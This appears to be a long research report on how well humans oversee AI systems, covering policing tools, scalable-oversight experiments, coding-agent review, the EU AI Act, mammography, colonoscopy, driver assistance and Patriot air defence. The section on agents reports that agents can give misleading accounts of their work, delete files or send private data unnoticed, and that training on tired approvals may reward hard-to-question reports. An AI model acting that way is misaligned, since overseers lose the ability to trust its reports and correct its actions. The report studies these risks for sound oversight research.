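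Relins and Birks recommend that police forces prefer a narrow tool wherever one is viable, and record their reasons when they choose a general one. They want forces to pause operational use of general-purpose AI until researchers can evaluate it on specific police tasks and have enough findings to describe how it behaves. An independent regulator would decide when the evidence is sufficient. They expect police to adopt the technology eventually and do not argue for rejecting it outright.

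### What a measured error rate does for an overseer

Narrow tools in criminal justice have also failed badly, as Relins and Birks acknowledge. They cite studies of the limits of predicting who will reoffend and of software that classified faces less accurately for some groups than for others. These failures partly support their case, because researchers could expose them by comparing error rates between groups. Bias is much harder to detect in thousands of written reports that describe one group's behaviour as "aggressive" and another's as "distressed".

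A fixed output can be harder to check than an open-ended one, even when the tool's error rate has been measured. The error rate shows how often the tool is wrong, but not which outputs are wrong. Suppose a tool predicts that a suspect will reoffend, and 70% of such predictions come true. An officer can't check this prediction when it is made, because the outcome isn't known yet. A summary of the suspect's file has no agreed error rate, but the officer can check it against the file right away.

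It is also uncertain how much the context humans have helps them check AI output. Dell'Acqua's recruiters could see the whole résumé, yet those with the 85%-accurate AI still seem to have overturned more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the work

Checking outputs reduces the time AI saves, by an amount that depends on how long each check takes. If a reviewer checks a share s of outputs, and each check takes a fraction k of the time needed to do the work by hand, the share of time saved is 1 − s × k, ignoring time spent on prompting and corrections.

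| Time per check, compared with doing the work | Time saved, checking half | Time saved, checking everything |
|---|---|---|
| The same (k = 1) | 50% | 0% |
| Half (k = 0.5) | 75% | 50% |
| A tenth (k = 0.1) | 95% | 90% |

Relins and Birks describe the top row, where checking each extra output uses up the time saved on it. Some open-ended work belongs much further down the table. A mathematician may need years to find a proof, but a computer can check every step of one written in a formal language. People can also recognise many answers they would not have found. If an AI suggests that the same van appears in two burglary reports, an officer can confirm it by opening both reports.

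Code is a less clear case because a computer can run tests on a program in seconds, but the tests cover only what somebody thought to test. Relins and Birks cite 2025 work by Rein in which AI-written code that passed its tests was often still unfit for use.

Summaries show why a single value of k can mislead. Suppose reading a long case file and summarising it takes four hours, and an AI produces a summary of 20 statements, each with a page reference. Looking up every reference, at two minutes each, takes 40 minutes and exposes the false statements, but it doesn't reveal that the summary left out a witness. To find that omission, the reviewer has to read the file, which might take another three hours and cut the total saving to 20 minutes. The argument from policing is close to right about omissions but too pessimistic about false statements.

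A police force could also check a random sample thoroughly. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects individual outputs, from systemic oversight, in which someone monitors many outputs together and changes the system or how people use it. Suppose analysts redo 300 of 10,000 summaries from scratch and find errors in 15. They can estimate the error rate at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3% to 8%, after doing 3% of the work of redoing every summary.

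The sample gives the force the kind of error rate that Relins and Birks value in narrow tools, and a reason to stop using the system if the rate is too high. But it catches only about 15 of some 500 errors. Sampling helps the force decide whether the system is good enough to use, but does little for a person whose inaccurate summary nobody checked. Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as an error, and repeat the exercise when the developer changes the model.

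Developers can also confine a general model to one task with a fixed output, such as answering yes or no to whether a report mentions a weapon. Relins and Birks argue that such a system still should not be treated as narrow. They hold that the classification "must follow the model, not the wrapper", because learned bias and other properties of the model remain whatever the interface looks like. In their view, even a general model that only extracts fields for a later program would make the whole chain general-purpose.

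That is a reasonable warning about hidden bias, but it goes too far as a claim about checking. Someone can label 1,000 reports by hand, measure how often the confined model is wrong and compare groups, just as they could with a purpose-built classifier. The reviewer then sees a yes or no and can reread the report. These advantages come from the fixed task, not from how the developer trained the model. However, confining the model doesn't pressure anyone to do the labelling, since the system will run without it.

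### How explanations affect checking

General systems usually give an explanation with their output, and a reviewer short of time may judge the explanation instead of the work. Relins and Birks cite research by Turpin and others showing that a model's step-by-step reasoning often does not reflect what determined its answer, so the reasoning is poor evidence of how the model works. It may still help a reviewer, who can easily check a claim such as "the witness changed her account on page 40" regardless of why the model made it.

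Persuasive wording is more worrying. Relins and Birks cite experiments by Hackenburg and others with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 people, in which training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. They infer that a well-made argument may be no more reliable than a poor one, and may even be less reliable. The experiments concerned political persuasion, so they are only indirect evidence about police summaries. But graders in the Boston Consulting Group experiment had the same problem, rating wrong recommendations as more coherent when consultants had used AI.

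*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could improve on the answers of a model they knew to be right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. The study is part of research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to check systems more capable than themselves.

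In one experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, questioned an early OpenAI model and then answered again. The model's own answer was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both possible answers.

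People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the model, while the model alone was right 75% of the time. When the model's own answer was wrong, people reached the correct answer in 72 of 192 cases, a catch rate of 37.5%. Together with their overall accuracy, this implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's correct answers. Some of the catches were luck, since the model itself gave arguments for the correct answer in 20 of the 72 conversations.

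Seeing arguments for both sides made people less deferential. On average, people who saw them raised their odds on the model's answer about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who did not. They were also significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, though their overall accuracy was not significantly higher (73% compared with 69%). The benefit on wrong answers came from an exploratory analysis and needs to be replicated, but it suggests that explanations reduce over-reliance when they give people a reason to disagree.

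In a second experiment, which gave people much more time, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 such questions each. The freelancers read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes per question researching it online without AI. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer. The freelancers were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it.

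The research made participants more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, a wrong legal answer may cite a real rule but misapply it, and a reader who looks up the rule will find that it exists.

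Another ten people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Redoing the work was about as accurate as checking the AI's answer, and neither was more accurate than simply accepting it. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, especially as their scores ranged from 50% to 90%. The experiment also didn't include people who saw the model's answer without its reasoning, so it cannot separate the effect of a fluent explanation from the effect of knowing the AI's conclusion.

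Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment by Bowman and others, in which people working with a model had done better than either the model or people working alone. On factual questions, people who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. The successful participants may have answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This resembles the division of labour that Relins and Birks describe for narrow tools, in which the person contributes knowledge that the system lacks, and its advantage shrinks as models come to know more.

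### Defects that pass the tests

Programming is a good way to test whether checking work means redoing it, because researchers can plant a defect and see who finds it. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they had accepted plausible results and noticed the lapse only afterwards. They then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent.

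The agent's first attempt was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others it had an error that made the supplied tests fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent defect, which the tests did not catch. Participants were told in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They wore glasses that tracked their gaze.

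Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the team had results, or 39%. The figures below trace where the others failed.

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Made some check beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

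Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, such as reading the code directly.

Most of them therefore made some check, but the largest drop in numbers was between those who made any check and those who made a relevant one. In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal this defect, because the balance should then be zero, but running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its work might not.

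That test takes far less time than writing the program, so checking code need not mean redoing it. But the tester has to realise that refunds are a risk. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely delegated. Checking is quick mainly for people who know the subject well enough to guess what might be wrong, which fits a weaker version of the argument from policing.

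Participants were usually confident even when they had failed to fix a silent defect. In 34 of 43 such cases, they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The time they spent was a better sign of whether they had fixed the defect than their confidence was. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved it and 5.8 minutes on the others. On the tasks where they resolved it, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who judged oversight by visible activity could therefore easily reward the wrong people.

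Errors were common in this experiment, unlike in the research on vigilance and rare targets. A third of all tasks contained a silent defect, so rarity can't explain the misses. This suggests that people can have a low catch rate on work that is hard to evaluate, even when errors are common and they are looking at the output. But the experiment had no comparison group checking a fixed output with the same error rate, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from open-endedness. Detection rates also varied by task, from 8% to 75%.

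Visible failures made participants more alert to silent defects at most briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failing tests, but only 1 of 11, among six people, when a correct task came in between. Across all the tasks, it made no difference whether a silent defect came before or after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive, and it would be unwise to rely on an agent's obvious mistakes to keep its users alert to the hidden ones.

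### Agents that work faster than people can review

Those participants checked one short function at a time. An agent doing a longer job may search files, call other software, revise its plan and pass work to other agents before it produces anything for a person to read. If it takes 200 steps in ten minutes and a person needs 30 seconds to understand each, a full review takes an hour and 40 minutes. Reviewing only the result is quicker but may not reveal that the agent deleted a file or sent private data elsewhere.

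Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents put users in an impossible position, because users must pursue their own goal while following the agent's plan, judging each permission request and anticipating side effects. The low catch rate in Anthropic's trial of permission prompts is consistent with this. Agents can also give misleading accounts of what they did, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's report may approve work that differs from it.

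Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer", because people who delegate a task get less practice at it and so become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly. Bainbridge made much the same point about plant operators. Mitchell and colleagues add a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models, so if tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident, simplified reports that are even harder to question.

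The evidence for this is uneven. Mitchell and colleagues draw on research about automation, studies of lost skills and weaker critical thinking among AI users, and developers' own accounts of fatigue. They did not measure overseers of agents over time, and they present the feedback loop as a risk rather than a finding. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people improved, fixing 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. But between rounds they learned how their first three solutions had done, and ordinary users of agents seldom get such quick or clear feedback. An hour or two in a laboratory can also reveal little about skills that fade over months.

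Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt to them as they did to search engines. They also point out that a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. They accept that better explanations and activity logs help, but they expect people to skim them and warn that explanations can themselves encourage unwarranted trust.

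Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, so that the reviewer sees how they relate, while automated checks handle anything that does not need judgement. Reviewers could record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Employers could plant known errors, as in the sentinel tasks described earlier, rotate people between jobs, have them regularly work without AI, and stop rewarding them for how much they produce. Mitchell and colleagues did not test this combination. Most of these changes take time, so they would improve oversight partly by giving up some of the speed that makes agents attractive, which is the trade-off Relins and Birks describe.

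### What Article 14 requires

European law relies on the overseer whether the system is narrow or general. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, and the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page places the main duty on the provider, the company that supplies the system. The provider must enable overseers to do several things, "as appropriate and proportionate". This duty is easier to meet for a tool like the head-scan classifier than for a general agent.

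| What overseers must be able to do | Head-scan tool | General agent |
|---|---|---|
| Understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Two kinds of error, which the hospital can count | Uneven ability across tasks that nobody listed in advance |
| Stay aware of automation bias | Possible, though awareness may not prevent it | The same, with persuasive explanations as well |
| Interpret the output correctly | A marked region and a probability | Prose, code or a long series of actions |
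| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Ignore the flag and read the scan | Some actions are irreversible |
| Stop it in a safe state | Carry on without the tool | A half-finished job may have no safe state |

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, make a similar criticism, arguing that Article 14 presupposes behaviour that people can follow in real time and actions they can halt or reverse. They also find a gap in responsibility. Providers must design oversight measures or specify them for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must appoint competent overseers and monitor the system, but the Act does not clearly oblige them to implement the provider's measures.

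That gap matters because many causes of oversight failure, such as time pressure and competing tasks, arise in the deployer's workplace. *Automation bias in the AI Act* likewise concludes that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Telling overseers about automation bias is a weak remedy, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that neither training nor instructions prevented it.

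Many general systems will fall outside Article 14, which applies only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in a listed area such as education or the administration of justice. An office assistant that summarises contracts may meet neither condition, even if its users check it poorly. Classification is often difficult even for more specific uses. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study by the AppliedAI Initiative in which experts could not conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

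The requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer and they do not apply yet. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The National Law Review reports that the earlier date covers law enforcement.

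Article 14's strictest checking rule applies to a narrow kind of tool, systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, migration, border and asylum authorities on the grounds that requiring two checks would be disproportionate.

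## Whether a human checker helps in medicine, driving and air defence

The rule that two people must confirm a biometric match assumes that people improve on what an AI system does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of people or AI was better alone.

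### When people and AI do worse together

The analysis uses Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) of the scores. Combinations did worse than the better partner, with an average g of −0.23. If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would score at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results, where the 50th would mean no loss.

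People and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues describe one research team's experiments in which people and an AI together did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another, though the design and the AI's accuracy were the same. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the combination 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect the results differed because people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but they did not test that explanation.

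In more than 95% of the systems analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so most of these experiments resemble oversight. They suggest that if a hospital bought a more accurate AI, staff who had improved on the old system's results could make the new system's results worse.

The type of task mattered too. Combinations showed a loss when people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27) and an apparent gain when they created something open-ended (g = 0.19). The gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The gain is compatible with the argument that open-ended work is hard to check, because a person who writes a story with an AI contributes to it, so the result can improve even if neither catches the other's mistakes.

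Recchia and colleagues point out that the average loss disappeared when the 2024 analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which suggested that it might be temporary. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found a loss again in a newer and almost entirely different set of experiments, all with generative AI.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
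| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |

The 2026 comparison with the better partner uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments measured the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. In both analyses, results varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace.

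The two sets of experiments are a weak comparison of narrow systems with broad ones, because an experiment usually gives all its participants the same task, which removes most of the difficulty of overseeing a general assistant. The similar results suggest only that switching to generative AI has not by itself solved the problem of combining people with AI.

The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. That fits the earlier fact-checking experiment, in which the best arrangement gave the AI the cases it was confident about. The 2026 analysis also linked explanations from the AI to larger gains over people alone, although the 2024 analysis had found no significant effect. Both findings are exploratory, and experiments that included explanations may have differed in other ways.

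### Why a loss does not mean a low catch rate

A person who reviews an AI's answers can correct wrong ones and spoil right ones. The accuracy of the combination is therefore:

combined accuracy = AI accuracy + share of answers corrected − share of answers spoiled

In the hotel-review experiment, the AI alone got 73% of answers right, while the human and AI together got 69%. Very different overseers could have produced the same four-point drop.

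| Errors corrected, out of 27 | Right answers spoiled, out of 73 | Catch rate | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0% | 69% |
| 10 | 14 | 37% | 69% |
| 20 | 24 | 74% | 69% |

The overseer in the last row catches three-quarters of the AI's errors but overrules it too readily, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters seem to have done.

A gain is more informative because it sets a minimum catch rate. In the bird experiment, people and the AI together scored 17 points higher than the AI alone, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors the AI made in every 100 cases, a catch rate of at least 63%. They must have corrected more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones.

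An overseer who lowers accuracy may still reduce harm. The overseer in the middle row corrects 10 errors but changes 14 right answers to wrong ones. This reduces harm overall if an uncaught error does more than 1.4 times as much damage as an error the overseer introduces. In cancer screening, for example, a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary follow-up appointment, but an average accuracy score counts them equally.

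To find the catch rate, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong. Several medical studies have done this.

### Mammograms the AI got wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists saw suggestions that supposedly came from an AI while rating mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

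| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is in effect the catch rate. Experience helped, but even the very experienced group let through more than half of the wrong suggestions. The errors weren't rare enough to explain this, since 30% of the suggestions in the second set were wrong. The ten correct suggestions at the start may have built up trust that the radiologists were slow to lose.

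It is harder to say how much of the damage the suggestions caused, because the researchers acknowledged, according to Diagnostic Imaging, that they had not compared these readings with readings done without AI. Some of the mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been difficult to read anyway. A wrong BI-RADS category also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how they work with a real product.

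In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) made the missing comparison, using a commercial AI. Ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and then read the same cases with it six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy cases that it wrongly flagged.

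The typical reader working without AI found 71% of the cancers that the AI missed, but the same readers found only 39% when they used it. For every 14 cancers the AI missed, its failure to flag them led readers to miss about four or five that they could find by themselves.

The readers' eyes paused almost as often on these cases as before, 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47. Such a small change seems unlikely to explain the whole drop. The readers may have looked at a tumour and then dismissed it because the AI had not marked it, which would be automation bias more than complacency. But the pause rate covers the whole image, so it doesn't measure how long they looked at the tumour itself.

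Even when the AI wrongly flagged healthy cases, readers correctly cleared more of them with AI (39%) than without it (21%). This may be because a low suspicion score from the AI can reassure readers, although it has flagged the case. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one such case, in which the AI marked three areas but gave them scores of only 10% to 35%. Six of the ten readers had marked the case as suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so after seeing the scores.

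The study was small, and every reader did the unaided round first, so something other than the AI may have changed between rounds. Nearly half the AI's results were wrong, far more than in normal screening. If readers noticed this, they had good reason to distrust the AI, which makes the 39% more worrying. But 40 of the 60 women had cancer, and readers might behave differently in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare.

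Some catch rates in this field are higher. AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider* reports a study from Milan in which radiologists resisted deliberately wrong AI advice in about two-thirds of cases.

The Cologne researchers suggested showing radiologists the AI's confidence, explaining how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The British readers saw suspicion scores on the areas the AI marked, but they get no visible warning of a cancer it leaves unmarked. Pesapane (2026), in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends the simpler precaution of reading the image before looking at the AI's result. This keeps the AI from influencing the reader's first impression, but it saves less time than the AI otherwise could.

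### Better screening despite a low catch rate

The largest trial of AI-assisted mammography so far found it safe, although these studies make it look dangerous. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to screening with or without AI support. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the system gave each mammogram a risk score, which was used to determine whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

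*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results after two years of follow-up. The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some are cancers the radiologists missed, and others grow between screenings.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
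|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found significantly more cancers without raising more false alarms. It also cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The difference of 11 interval cancers could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The trial did show, as it set out to, that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%.

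Finding more cancers at screening also does not necessarily prevent more harm, since some would never have made the woman ill. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better guide. The AI group had fewer that were large (38 against 48) and fewer of an aggressive type (43 against 59), though these comparisons are only descriptive.

The trial and the British reading study can both be right. The reading study measured what happens when the AI misses a cancer, while the trial counted all cancers, including those that radiologists found because the AI marked them. The table below shows an example with 1,000 cancers, of which the AI marks 900. The 71% and 39% come from Taib and colleagues, and the other rates are invented.

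| | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 900 cancers the AI marks | 720 (80%) | 855 (95%) |
| 100 cancers the AI misses | 71 (71%) | 39 (39%) |
| All 1,000 | 791 | 894 |

The radiologists become much worse at catching the AI's misses, but the number of cancers nobody finds falls from 209 to 106. At these rates, AI support would do harm only if the AI missed more than about 32% of cancers. In the reading study it missed 35%, because the researchers had chosen the cases that way.

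The Swedish design also focused human attention on the cases the AI scored as riskiest. That would be much harder with general agents because their stated confidence is so unreliable.

ScienceBlog cautions that the results may not apply elsewhere, because all the mammograms went to one reading centre, which used one AI system and experienced radiologists. History is also a reason for caution. Pesapane recalls that American clinics widely adopted an older technology, computer-aided detection, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the expected benefit.

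### Nurses with good and bad advice

Radiologists examine an image that contains most of what they need, whereas intensive-care nurses have to interpret many changing measurements. An AI early-warning tool reduces these measurements to a prediction. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a test of such a tool with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses.

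Each participant reviewed ten historical cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with an AI's percentage estimate of the risk of an emergency, with its notes on the patient's vital signs, or with both. They performed well if they gave high ratings to patients who went on to have an emergency and low ratings to the others.

The researchers' method, Joint Activity Testing, tests people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly, and reports the results for each separately. Compared with working without AI, participants performed 53% to 67% better with the AI's most accurate predictions and 96% to 120% worse with its most misleading ones. Adding the notes to the prediction made no significant difference, and the notes alone had an effect similar to the prediction's but weaker.

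The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy, and its misleading predictions caused nurses to misjudge cases they handled well alone. Their strengths seemed complementary, so they should have been able to cover for each other, but the nurses did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. Morey and colleagues found no sign that the nurses had stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

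The nurses needed a way to tell good predictions from bad ones. Their failure differs from that of an operator who rarely checks a gauge, so paying people to try harder, as in the economic models, might not help much.

The researchers also say that neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes, but the mammography experiment suggests that experience helps at least somewhat. The nursing study included only 12 licensed nurses, so it is weak evidence on this question. Its participants also rated their concern in a test rather than treating patients, and a nurse at the bedside might notice that a patient looks unwell despite a low score.

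The two percentages do not measure how often the tool would mislead nurses on a ward. If it misled them in one case in a hundred, the average result would still look excellent, so the researchers object to judging such tools by their averages.

### Whether using AI weakens the checker

Bainbridge and, more recently, Mitchell and colleagues warned that people who leave work to a machine lose the skill they need to check it. In medicine, researchers have tested this idea mainly in colonoscopy.

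During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for growths called polyps, and an AI can mark possible ones on the video. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

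A fall of six points is large, but the study compared two periods and did not assign doctors or patients at random. Changes in the patients, the workload or the procedures doctors chose to use the AI for could explain some of the fall.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

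| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced doctors were significantly better or worse at the end than at the start, after allowing for differences between patients. Among the experienced doctors, three improved and three got worse.

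Pedersen and colleagues argue that the two studies measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI in some procedures while still using it in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Any loss of skill might therefore fade once doctors stop using AI. That would be less reassuring for a hospital that keeps using AI and relies on doctors to notice what it misses than for one that abandons it.

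The Norwegian trial can't rule out a loss of skill either. For experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp ran from 24% lower to 12% higher. At the lower end, their detection rate would have dropped from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as in Poland, although the two studies counted different polyps. The AI also gave these doctors no measurable benefit while they used it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase, and doctors who are still learning may improve for reasons unrelated to AI.

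Both colonoscopy studies concern a single visual skill that doctors practise constantly. A user of a general assistant may hand over drafting, calculation and research, and practise none of them. Skill loss could therefore be a bigger problem with broad systems, but neither study tests this.

### Driver assistance and driverless cars

Driver assistance systems such as Tesla's Autopilot can steer, accelerate and brake on many kinds of road, but the driver must watch the road constantly and be ready to take over. Driverless taxis such as Waymo's operate only within areas the company has mapped. Driver assistance therefore resembles a broad, unreliable system, while a driverless taxi resembles a narrow, reliable one.

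But driver assistance can look very reliable to the driver. A system that needs the driver to intervene once every 500 miles is far too dangerous to leave unsupervised, yet at 50 miles an hour its driver would see ten hours of competent driving between failures. A coding agent's user is in much the same position after a long run of harmless permission prompts.

Drivers do become less attentive as they get used to such systems. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) lent 20 volunteers cars, some of which could keep themselves in the centre of a lane. After a month with that feature, drivers were more than twice as likely as when they first had the car to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. Only ten people used the feature, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the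 increase is consistent with laboratory research on complacency.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, reached a similar conclusion about Autopilot. By the time it closed its investigation in 2024, it had identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. It concluded that Autopilot's checks on drivers' attention were too weak for how much the system allowed drivers to do, which left a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected and what the system could handle.

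Those crashes don't show how often drivers catch the system's mistakes, because a list of crashes leaves out drivers who took over in time, and nobody knows how many there were. The regulator's finding is as much about the system's design as about the people using it, because a car can be built to monitor where its driver is looking and require attention. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety rated 14 systems on such safeguards and found only one acceptable.

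Driverless cars appear to be safer than human drivers where they operate. Waymo's researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars were involved in 85% fewer crashes that resulted in a suspected serious injury or a death. Waymo was assessing its own product, and the result applies only to the areas it had chosen to serve.

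The comparison with oversight doesn't hold for driverless taxis, because they have no driver to check them. Remote staff can advise when a car can't determine how to proceed, but they don't watch every mile ready to brake. The catch rate is therefore close to zero, and for almost every driving error, only the car and other road users can prevent harm. Waymo's safety record shows that a reliable system can do without a driver who checks it, but not whether such a driver would pay attention.

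In 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, with a safety operator behind the wheel, when it struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator had been looking at a phone. It also blamed Uber for failing to monitor its operators or guard against complacency. The car was still being developed and probably needed a human to intervene fairly often, yet it drove well enough for the operator to look away.

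Crash rates can't show whether driver assistance or a driverless service is easier to oversee, because people choose when to switch assistance on, often on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. The two kinds of car also differ in sensors, speeds and roads. A fair test would put attentive and inattentive drivers in the same cars on the same routes, which would be difficult to do safely outside a simulator.

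### The Patriot shootings of 2003

With mammograms and self-driving taxis, an AI's reliability can make up for human checkers catching few of its errors, because each error affects one patient or a few people on the road. In air defence, one mistaken missile launch can kill an entire aircrew, and the operators may have less than a minute to prevent it.

The Patriot system detects incoming missiles and aircraft by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards them. During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003, killing both crew, and an American F/A-18 on 2 April, killing its pilot.

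The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the first incident found that the system had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

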